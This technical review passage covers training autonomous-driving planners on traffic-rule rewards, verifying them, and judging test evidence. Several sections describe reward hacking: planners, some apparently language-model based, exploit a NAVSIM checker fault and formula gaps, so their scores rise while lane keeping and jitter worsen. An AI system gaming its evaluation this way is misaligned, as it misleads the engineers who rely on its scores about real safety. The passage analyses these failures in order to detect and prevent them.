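Another option is to penalise unnecessary stops. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this penalty as large as the reward for a correct stop. An alternative design with thresholds made the car stop too early. With lower thresholds, the car avoided the penalty entirely and learned to break the rules.

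### Differences between the formula and the law

If a formula omits an exception, training can make lawful driving worse. One formula in the early prediction experiments required cars to slow to below 1 m/s near any traffic light, whatever its colour. A planner trained on it would raise its score by slowing to that speed at green lights.

If the score omits a duty, the planner can neglect it without losing points. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, showed this with NAVSIM's original PDM score, which gives no weight to driving direction. They built 42 pairs of trajectories with the same speed profile and nearly equal progress. One trajectory in each pair followed the route, while the other was shifted sideways and went against the direction of traffic for an average of 8.8 m. The average scores of the two sets differed by only 0.002 points out of 100.

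### One checker for training and testing

If the same program computes both the training reward and the test score, a planner can score well by learning that program's errors. This probably happened with the supposedly icy roads in Dagda and colleagues' study. Testing on new images does not help, because the program makes the same kind of mistake on them.

Training a planner on a checker's scores, or using them to select plans, also makes the checker's errors more common among the planner's final choices. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of unlawful plans. If a planner generates 1,000 unlawful plans, about 10 will pass, and whichever of those it picks will be unlawful.

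Because of a numerical fault that Wei and colleagues found, the checker in one NAVSIM setup hardly penalises a planner for leaving the road. Someone who used this setup for both training and testing would not see the problem in the results.

Wei and colleagues exposed the fault by testing planners that cannot detect other road users. Besides the planner that drove straight ahead, they tested one that followed the lanes of its route. It also outscored the human drivers, with 79.2, but its score fell to 45.1, far below theirs, when the researchers bypassed the faulty calculation. This test is easy to run. If planners that cannot detect traffic do well on a rule score, a high score cannot show that a planner responds to traffic, though even a rule score on which they do badly may not measure safe driving.

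### What changed besides the score

Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after optimisation, without retraining them. Five had moved from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense had switched from imitating an expert to predicting reward scores. TOAD keeps its network fixed and searches at run time for a trajectory with a high predicted score.

The tests of these planners used NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes and measured several aspects of driving separately. Heading jitter is the sum of changes in how sharply the planned path turns, so a wobbly path has a high value. The tracking gap is the largest distance between the planned path and the path the simulated car follows. The table gives the change after optimisation, with scores out of 100. An asterisk marks changes that did not pass every statistical check.

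| Planner | PDM score | Direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (rad) | Tracking gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | +4.2 | −1.3 | −5.8 | +1.19 | +0.32 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | +3.5 | −0.6 | −2.5 | +0.92 | +0.40 |
| Qwen-Drive | +2.6 | −0.1* | −1.2 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| DiffusionDrive | +2.9 | −1.3 | −2.0 | +1.37 | +0.66 |
| NoRD | +10.8 | +1.7 | +1.4 | −0.22 | 0.00* |
| GTRS-Dense | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +0.02* | −0.05 |
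| TOAD | +0.1* | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.14 | +0.01 |

Lane keeping got worse for every planner except NoRD. Jitter more than doubled for both versions of ReCogDrive and for DiffusionDrive.

The extended PDM score, which includes direction and lane keeping, still rose by almost 2 points for both versions of ReCogDrive and for Qwen-Drive. The gains for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense shrank to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and TOAD's score fell by 0.3. The planners had therefore improved in some respects, but less than they appeared to on the original score.

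Scores based on thresholds hide some changes in driving. NAVSIM's comfort term is pass or fail, and the planners failed it in only 0.14% of cases, so it hardly distinguishes smooth driving from jerky. The same problem appears with Plan-R1, a planner tested in nuPlan. In closed-loop tests where other traffic did not react to the planner, reinforcement learning raised its overall score from 85.5 to 88.9, and it left the road less often. Its average peak in forward jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, but its comfort score did not measurably change.

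The simulator also smooths out bad plans before scoring them, because its controller steers a simulated car along each plan only as closely as the vehicle model allows. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated driving. Zhu and colleagues also smoothed the optimised DiffusionDrive's plans with a moving average, which removed at least 70% of the jitter but changed the average score by less than one point.

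### When the gains depend on the controller

Zhu and colleagues then ran five of the planners in closed loop for four seconds in 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second. One version of the test used the controller, and the other, called playback, placed the car exactly where the plan put it. The table gives the PDM scores before and after optimisation.

| Planner | With controller | Playback |
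|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Three planners drove better after reinforcement learning when tested with the controller, but worse under playback, which doesn't use it. For example, training reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 under playback.

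Repeated planning seems to have caused much of this reversal. When Qwen-Drive followed its first plan throughout, switching between the controller and playback barely changed its score. In an earlier playback test, 83% of its plans included a slowdown after the first half second, but each new plan tended to replace that slowdown with a higher speed. In one scene the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road.

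A real car also has a controller between the plan and the wheels, so playback is in some ways the less realistic test. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and a controller can legitimately work well together. The reversal shows that the improvement may not carry over to a car with a different controller, but it does not show that reinforcement learning made these planners worse drivers.

### Closing two gaps in a human-preference reward

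Rewards based on human judgement can also have gaps. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, each with up to three trajectories that people had rated. The standard score compares a plan with these trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds and keeps the best result.

A plan can therefore wander between the two time points without losing anything. It can also match whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to copy. Lu and colleagues changed the training reward to check the plan every second from 1 to 5 seconds. They also replaced the maximum with a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the human ratings:

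weight of trajectory p = e^(τ·rating of p) / sum of e^(τ·rating) over all rated trajectories

Suppose two trajectories have ratings of 10 and 6. If the score is the maximum, a plan that matches only the second trajectory scores 6. With τ = 0.3, the weights are 0.77 and 0.23, so the same plan scores about 1.4, and a plan that matches only the first trajectory scores 7.7.

The planner was trained on 338 driving sequences and tested on 100 others with the standard score. It started at about 7.7, and the recorded human drives scored 8.13 on the full set of rated scenes. The table gives the highest test score it reached during training.

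| Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 7.99 |
| More time points | 7.97 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |
| More time points, plain average | 7.83 |

The improvement came from replacing the maximum. Adding time points did not raise the score, but the test measures plans only at 3 and 5 seconds, so we can't tell from it whether they wandered less in between. Lu and colleagues also used the test sequences to choose the best training checkpoint, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

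In another version, all the sampled plans for a scene used the same predicted manoeuvre. Its score on the training sequences kept rising while its test score fell. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, though it could also be ordinary overfitting to 338 sequences. Researchers can detect this kind of failure by testing on new scenes, but not a loophole in the formula that the planner can exploit in every scene. To find such loopholes, they also need measures that were not part of the reward, like those of Zhu and colleagues.

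### Checking a reward before training

Some flaws are visible in the reward itself. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, such as staying central in the lane, instead of a result |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher |
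| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would |
| Loopholes | Trained policies repeat bad behaviour that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy performs well |
| Incomplete description | A publication omits details such as the full reward or when a drive ends |

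"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, it could compare how the reward function scores a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

The risk check finds the crash rate above which a car would score higher by staying parked than by driving. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway loses 50, and parking earns 0. Driving breaks even with two crashes for every successful trip, or one crash per 10 km driven. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points. None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They acknowledge that a very large penalty can teach an unskilled policy not to move,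 and suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually.

The PDM score passes the preference check but fails the risk check. A stationary car that could have moved scores up to 58 out of 100 (7/12), while a car that causes a crash with another road user scores 0. If a perfect drive scores 100, moving earns a higher average score than staying still whenever the chance of success is above 58%.

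The first check is hard to apply to traffic rules because they prescribe ways of driving. But Knox and colleagues count obeying the law among the things a driving reward may need to measure, so a term for a legal duty is easier to justify than one for a habit such as driving in the centre of the lane.

### Planners that improved on other measures

Optimising a score sometimes improves aspects of driving that the score leaves out. NoRD was trained on the PDM score, which doesn't measure direction, lane keeping or jitter, and it improved on all three. It also improved in closed loop with and without the controller. Plan-R1's planned paths became less jittery, although its nuPlan score does not measure jitter.

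NoRD had more room to improve, since its imitation version scored only 73.8. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may have kept it from producing the wobbly paths seen in other planners. TOAD also improved with both forms of execution, and its search penalizes discomfort and straying from the original plan. Zhu and colleagues consider these restrictions possible explanations but did not test the planners without them.

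Rewarding a planner for staying close to human driving is not always enough. Qwen-Drive's reward included a term for matching the recorded trajectory, much like the imitation penalty in Dagda and colleagues' reward. Qwen-Drive's jitter rose far less than ReCogDrive's, but it had the largest drop under playback. The term compares each plan with the recording separately, so it may do little to prevent errors that build up over several plans.

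## Why is high measured compliance not a guarantee?

Suppose an engineer has encoded a traffic rule correctly, and the planner has found no way to exploit the score. Training still aims at something weaker than a guarantee. Let ρ(s) be the exact robustness of the planner's driving in situation s, where a situation includes the road, the starting positions and speeds, and everything the other road users go on to do. The two aims are then:

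training: make the average of ρ(s) over the sampled situations as high as possible

guarantee: ρ(s) ≥ 0 in every situation s that the assumptions allow

Measured compliance is an average over a finite list of situations. A single violation makes a guarantee false, and it could occur anywhere in the usually infinite set of situations that the guarantee covers.

### A better average can hide a violation

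Suppose planner A has a robustness of +1 in 999 situations and −5 in one, while planner B has a robustness of +0.2 in all 1,000. A's average is (999 − 5)/1,000, or 0.994, and B's is 0.2. Training that maximises average robustness therefore favours A, even though A breaks the rule once and B never does.

The rule loss max(0, m − ρ) partly corrects this, because a planner gains nothing by exceeding the margin m. The outcome depends on the margin:

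| Margin m | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0052 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0055 | 0.3 |

With a margin of 0.5, the value Meng and Fan used for their junction planner, the loss is again lower for A. So although the margin made their planner comply more often, it can let a slightly larger safety buffer in many situations outweigh a serious violation in one.

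Training on the worst sampled situation instead of the average would favour B, but B's behaviour outside the sample would still be unknown.

### Rare violations add up

If a planner has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule in each scenario, and the scenarios are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 scenarios without a violation is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore about 63%.

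| Violation chance per scenario | At least one in 100 | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Few of the planners described so far come close to a violation rate of 0.1%. Meng and Fan's junction planner satisfied its formula in 95.7% of short stretches of driving. If those stretches were independent, a run of 20 would include at least one violation 58% of the time.

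Scenarios on the same drive share weather, roads and traffic, so they are not independent. This affects how violations are distributed, but at a rate of 0.1% the expected number is still one per 1,000 scenarios. If a planner fails only at one badly marked junction, someone who commutes through it may experience a violation every day, while most passengers will never experience one.

### Where violations can still come from

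When training stops, the planner may still break the rule even in the situations it was trained on. When Meng and Fan optimised single trajectories without a network, gradient descent failed to satisfy the formula about a quarter of the time. Training a network is harder, because one set of weights has to work for every situation.

Even a planner with zero violations in training could break a rule in situations that fall between the training samples. For example, the gap to the car in front can take any value, and training samples only some of them. Meng and Fan's simulated ship stayed safe in only 6% of cases after they moved one obstacle and enlarged another. In closed-loop driving, the planner's small errors can also carry the car into positions that training never covered.

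The score itself can be wrong. A smooth score can have the wrong sign, and even an exact score is usually computed only at discrete time steps. At 20 m/s, a car 4.5 m long passes over any point on the road in 0.225 s. A collision check every half second could miss the car hitting a pedestrian, because the car could be just short of them at one step and past them at the next.

If the measured quantity can change only so fast, an engineer can rule out violations between checks by requiring a margin at each check. Every moment lies within a quarter of a second of some check. If the distance between two cars changes by at most 5 m/s, it can differ from the nearest checked value by at most 1.25 m. A car with at least 1.25 m to spare at every check therefore complies between the checks too. But this argument needs a limit on the other car's speed, and an engineer cannot get that limit from the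 samples alone.

Finally, on the road the planner calculates its predicates from sensor data. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle drove at 30 m/s behind a car doing 25 m/s, and a gap of 24 m scored −2.2. If the perception system overestimates the other car's speed by 1 m/s, the required gap falls from 26.2 m to 23.0 m and the score becomes +1.0. If it misses the car, the planner evaluates the premise "a car is in front" as false and counts the rule as satisfied at any distance.

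Manas and colleagues name the reliability of perception as one of the main difficulties for lawful automated driving. They give the example of small, deliberate changes to an image that make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They also report that it is NP-hard to check exactly whether small input changes can alter the conclusions of a combined neural and logical system, so no known method is fast on large systems in the worst case. Researchers therefore use approximate checks, which can fail to confirm that a reliable system is reliable.

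### What a finite sample cannot teach

More training data would narrow some of these gaps. But for rules without a time limit, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no finite amount of experience in an unknown environment is enough for even a fairly weak guarantee.

The result concerns "probably approximately correct" guarantees for rules in linear temporal logic (LTL). The engineer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, training must then produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

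For example, suppose a policy has to follow the rule "never crash" and chooses between two actions at each step. Most of the time, neither action changes anything. But with a small probability p per step, one action leads to a state in which a crash is no longer possible, and the other leads to a crash. The policy doesn't know which is which.

Until one of these rare events happens in training, the two actions look identical and the policy can only guess. The chance of seeing such an event in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of trials:

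N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 trials if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The engineer doesn't know p, and it could always be smaller, so no number of trials chosen in advance is enough.

A wrong guess does so much harm because the rule has no time limit. If the policy keeps choosing the wrong action forever, it is certain to crash eventually, however small the crash probability p is at each step. Over 50 steps with p at one in a million, its chance of crashing is only 0.005%, which is smaller than most choices of ε. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, an LTL rule is learnable in this sense only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Always" and "eventually" without a time limit both fail this test. They note that Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem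 in the same year.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing reinforcement-learning algorithms on the two-action problem. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed far more trials to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

The theorem does not apply to rules with a fixed horizon, such as "keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds", but the guarantee for these rules is still much weaker than certainty. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, training has a 95% chance of producing a policy whose compliance is at most one percentage point below the best possible. Even if perfect compliance is possible, this policy may break the rule in one 5-second window out of 100. An hour of driving has 720 such windows, so at that rate a violation would be almost certain if the windows were independent.

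The positive half of the theorem also applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions. It guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that a neural network trained on camera images will learn the rule. Its bound on the number of trials grows with the number of states.

A finite number of trials can also be enough if an engineer knows that no relevant event has a probability below some minimum. In traffic, this would mean knowing how rarely a child runs out from between parked cars at any particular place. Alternatively, an algorithm can report the ε it has achieved rather than guarantee one in advance, but Yang and colleagues point out that this value can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

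### What a proof has to cover

A proof covers whole sets of situations instead of samples. It requires a model of how the vehicle responds to commands, and limits on what other road users can do, such as how hard they can brake. It must show that the network never causes a violation within those limits. According to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), a temporal formula proved this way holds on every path that the uncertain environment and the starting states allow.

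*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a verified drug-delivery system, points out that checking the network on its own is not enough. An engineer might prove that a network always brakes when the gap is below 20 m, but whether the car keeps its distance also depends on how hard it brakes, how the vehicle responds, and what the network does at each later step.

The usual method is reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states, such as all gaps from 79 to 100 m, and calculates a range that contains every command the network could give for them. The vehicle model then uses these states and commands to calculate a set that contains every possible next state, and the process repeats from that set. If no set includes a violation, the rule holds for all the starting states. If a set does include one, the result is inconclusive, because the sets are somewhat too large and the violation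 may be in a part that no real trajectory reaches.

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, extend this idea to any STL formula by converting the formula into a neural network. The conversion works because robustness consists of minimums and maximums, and a common building block of networks can compute both. This block, ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise:

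max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If the controller and the vehicle model are also ReLU networks, they can be joined with the network that computes robustness into a single network that takes a starting state and outputs the exact robustness. Proving that the system follows the rule then means showing that this output can never be negative. For other kinds of controller, Hashemi and colleagues use a limit on how fast the whole system's behaviour can change with its starting state.

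An adaptive cruise control benchmark gives an idea of the size of problem that current tools can handle. In Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, the requirement takes the form of a set of unsafe states, but it is equivalent to this STL formula, with the gap in metres and v as the ego vehicle's speed in m/s:

always, from 0 to 5 s: gap ≥ 10 + 1.4·v

The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU units and fewer than 2,000 weights. Six numbers describe the two cars: the position, speed and acceleration of each. The new tool, CLIPPER, proved the rule in 0.5 s, while the four other tools that succeeded took between 10 and 111 s. CLIPPER calculates upper and lower limits for the whole chain of network and vehicle steps. If the limits are too loose, it divides the problem into smaller cases, for example by splitting a range of speeds in two, and checks each separately.

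The proof covers a narrow range of situations. The ego vehicle starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the car in front at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The car in front always brakes the same way, slowing to about 23 m/s over the 5 seconds, and the proof would not apply if it braked harder. The proof also concerns a version of the model that moves in steps of 0.1 s, which Akinwande and colleagues caution behaves differently from the original continuous model.

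Across all the benchmarks, CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that appear to be true. No tool in the comparison proved the other two, which involve a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues state that the best tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems. The driving model that Dagda and colleagues fine-tuned, for example, has about a million times as many weights as the cruise controller and receives camera images instead of six numbers.

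Longer drives are also a problem because the calculated sets are slightly too large at every step, and each step starts from the previous enlarged set. If each step widened a set by 5%, an uncertainty of 1 m would grow to about 11 m after 50 steps and 130 m after 100. *Vancomycert* describes this as a basic limitation of such tools, which can therefore prove compliance only over a limited time.

It also describes a way around the limit, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first prove, without considering any network, that a system stays safe forever if every command lies within certain bounds. They then only have to check the network itself, to confirm that its commands always lie within those bounds. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

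### Restricting what the network can choose

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can instead prove something about the actions it is allowed to choose from. Krasowski and Althoff (2024) did this in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* for a simulated container ship that has to reach a goal while meeting one other vessel. They formalised the international collision rules in temporal logic. A ship that must give way has to make a clearly visible turn, and a ship with right of way has to hold course and speed.

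Their method, action masking, uses a program that tracks which rule applies and, before each decision, works out which actions comply. If the ship has right of way, only one action remains. If it has to give way, the program searches for manoeuvres that start with a turn of at least 20° in the correct direction, keep the two ships apart, and end with them off a collision course. If the ship's current course could meet any position the other ship might reach in the next three minutes, an emergency controller takes over.

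Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of policy, each with ten random seeds and 3 million steps per seed. The baseline had only rewards for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. The second added a reward for following traffic rules, and the third added both that reward and masking. The researchers tested all three on 600 artificial encounters, and tested the first two again with masking added after training.

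| Policy | Reached goal | Collisions | Violations per trip | Emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline, masked after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.06% of steps |
| Rule reward, masked after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% of steps |
| Rule reward, masked during training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% of steps |

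The rule reward alone reduced violations by only about 15%. During training, violations declined slightly but never reached zero, and the collision rate stayed at around 5%. The reward was a penalty based on the other ship's distance, direction and speed. It did not use the temporal-logic formulas, so this result is not a test of robustness rewards. A reward closer to the formulas might have worked better, but it would still have left the policy free to choose an unlawful action.

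With masking, there were no violations, even at the start of training, when the policy had learned nothing. This follows from the proof that every action left in the restricted set complies with the formalised rules. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses among those actions, so it would also hold for a network with random weights.

The ship did better under masking when its policy had also trained with masking. When the researchers added masking only after training, the share of trips that reached the goal fell from 90.7% to 47.6%. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that masking took these policies into states they had rarely or never visited. The policy that trained with masking reached the goal in 86.3% of trips and needed the emergency controller less often. Its training also included a small penalty for every step under emergency control, which directly discouraged such situations.

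This advantage did not appear in a second test, on 49 encounters from recorded ship traffic. The rule-reward policy with masking added after training reached the goal in 82.4% of trips, compared with 78.2% for the policy that trained with masking. It spent 1.84% of steps under emergency control, compared with 2.98%. Neither difference was statistically significant. These encounters were easier, so the restrictions probably interfered less with what the policies had learned.

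The proof holds only for open sea, exactly two ships and no measurement errors. Krasowski and Althoff explain that the collision rules are unclear for more than two ships, because a ship might have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another. They did not prove that a lawful manoeuvre always exists, and engineers have to tune the rules' time limits by hand to make this likely. The emergency manoeuvre is also unverified, because the law requires it to minimise risk without defining what that means. The absence of collisions is therefore only a test result, although the absence of rule violations follows from the proof.

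Researchers have applied similar checks to cars, even though cars share the road with many others and have to react within fractions of a second. Lin and colleagues check each planned trajectory against STL rules while the car is driving. If a trajectory breaks a rule, their method keeps it up to the latest moment at which a lawful alternative still exists and replaces the rest.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) restricts a large language model's choices. The model ranks possible actions, such as braking and staying in the lane. The system translates each action into a temporal-logic formula, combines it with the traffic rules, and uses reachability analysis to discard actions that cannot satisfy both. It carries out the highest-ranked remaining action, or a fail-safe plan if none remains.

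The check covers only a short period ahead, so the car needs the fail-safe plan to stay safe afterwards. The analysis slightly overestimates the set of states the car can reach while obeying the rules. If that set is empty, the action cannot be carried out lawfully. If it is not empty, a lawful trajectory may still not exist, so the car has to find one before acting. The SANDRA paper emphasises that the strength of the guarantee also depends on the predictions for other road users. If the system predicts only another driver's most likely behaviour, an unlikely manoeuvre can invalidate the check. Allowing for everything the driver could physically do makes the guarantee stronger, but fewer actions will pass the check in dense traffic.

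## What evidence does a rule-trained planner provide instead?

Verification tools cannot yet handle driving models of realistic size, so most evidence about rule-trained planners comes from tests. The conclusions a test can support depend on its design.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Test drives without a violation | A limit on how often the planner breaks the rule | The drives are independent and resemble those on the road |
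| Conformal prediction | A minimum robustness for a stated share of new drives | Test drives and new drives are exchangeable |
| Training with and without the rule | The rule caused the improvement | The versions differ in nothing else |
| Search for violations | A violation is possible | The simulator is realistic in that situation |

### How much does a clean test show?

As before, a planner that breaks the rule with probability p in each independent trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n trials without a violation. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

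upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n clean trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean trials. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%.

The formula assumes that the engineers finished the planner before they tested it. If they retrain it after every violation and repeat the same 300 scenarios until it passes them all, passing mainly shows that the planner can handle those 300.

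Only trials in which the rule applied count towards n, because the planner satisfies it automatically in the others. If a planner completes 3,000 drives without a violation but follows another car in only 300 of them, the bound on its violation rate when following is 1%. Counting all 3,000 drives gives a bound of 0.1% per drive, which is correct for roads this empty but would not hold in dense traffic.

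Even a trial that counts may be easy. A car 150 m ahead satisfies the rule's premise, but almost any planner would keep a safe distance from it. Gressenbuch and Althoff note in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that critical situations are rare in recorded data. A study could therefore also report how many encounters came within, say, 10 m of the required gap.

### When 3,000 frames are only 30 drives

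Researchers often count single frames, which are snapshots of the scene taken several times a second. Like scenarios on the same drive, frames from one drive are not independent trials.

Suppose 3,000 clean frames come from 30 drives of 100 frames each. If every frame counts as a trial, the formula gives a bound of 0.1%. But if the planner follows too closely throughout every drive in heavy rain, and 5% of drives take place in heavy rain, it breaks the rule in 5% of all frames. There is still a 21% chance (0.95^30) that none of the 30 test drives takes place in heavy rain.

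Survey statisticians correct for this with a correlation r, which is 0 if frames from the same drive are unrelated and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With 100 frames per drive:

effective number of trials = 3,000 / (1 + 99·r)

| Correlation r | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction is only approximate for rare events, and a test without violations gives no information about r, so it is more cautious to count drives instead of frames. Thirty clean drives give an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of drives with a violation. Because the drives are equally long, the same bound applies to the share of violating frames.

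The drives may not be independent if they pass through the same junction or come from the same recording. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups results by recorded scene, map or driving log before calculating confidence intervals. For differences between methods, it uses a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random 10,000 times and measures how much the result varies. This works badly when a test has no violations, because every random draw also contains none and the interval has zero width.

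The same caution applies to the best model from Dagda and colleagues, which never broke the priority rule in the test images. The upper bound on its violation rate depends on how many separate encounters with pedestrians and cyclists those images show.

### A minimum margin for the next drive

A count of violations doesn't measure how narrowly the planner complied. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to bound future ones, can work with the robustness value, which measures that margin. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies the method while a system is running, to predict from an incomplete trajectory whether the full one will satisfy a formula.

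One version of the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the finished planner in K separate drives, called calibration drives.
2. At a fixed moment in each drive, predict the robustness of the whole drive. When the drive is over, subtract the actual robustness to find the overestimate.
3. Choose an acceptable error probability δ. Sort the overestimates from lowest to highest and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it C.
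4. In a new drive, make the same prediction and subtract C. The actual robustness is at least this high with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Here are nine calibration drives for the safe-distance rule, with robustness in metres:

| Drive | Predicted | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
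| 6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

For δ = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so C is 0.8 m. If the predicted robustness for a new drive is +2.0 m, the actual robustness is at least +1.2 m with at least 80% probability. If the prediction is +0.5 m, the lower bound is −0.3 m, so the engineer cannot tell whether the car will comply.

The method works because the new drive's overestimate is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among the drives, and in eight of those ranks it is no larger than C. A 95% statement needs at least 19 calibration drives, and a 99.9% statement needs at least 999.

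The probability is an average over all drives, so it could be much lower in rain, and lower among the drives that the method marks as compliant. For example, if the method marks only the 40% of drives where the limit is above zero, an error rate of 20% across all drives means that up to half of the marked drives could break the rule.

The argument about positions also requires the calibration drives and the new drive to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten drives is equally likely. Retraining the planner after calibration or moving it from a simulator to the road breaks this assumption. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns that such shifts can make the results much less reliable even if the rule stays the same.

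*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows for a shift if engineers can limit its size. One way to measure the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the simulator and the road. If this distance is at most 3 percentage points, a 95% statement from the simulator holds with at least 92% probability on the road. If it could be more than 5 points, simulated drives alone cannot support a 95% statement. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often do not know the exact limit. They tested their method on a simulated drone swarm, not on cars.

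A controller can also act on a conformal limit. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a shield for a learned policy that controls an aircraft's throttle. At each step, the shield predicts the next airspeed with an error margin and calculates the lowest robustness within that margin. It applies the least restrictive throttle setting whose lowest robustness is positive. If no setting qualifies, it applies the one whose lowest robustness is greatest, so the rule may fail at that step. Because the shield changes how the aircraft flies, engineers would need to calibrate it on flights in which it was active.

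### Did the rule cause the improvement?

To show that a rule loss or reward was responsible for a low violation rate, researchers have to compare planners trained with and without that loss or reward, preferably in the same scenarios. The violation rate alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

The number of scenarios in which each planner breaks the rule is not enough to judge whether training helped. Suppose the original planner breaks the rule in 20 of 100 scenarios and the rule-trained planner in 12. If all 12 are among the original 20, training fixed eight scenarios and caused no new violations. If the planners were equally good, all eight changes would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. But the totals would be the same if training fixed 14 scenarios and caused violations in six others, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

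This comparison covers only two trained networks. The random seed also affects the violation rate, so researchers need to train each version several times. Testing the same two networks on more scenarios cannot replace those additional training runs.

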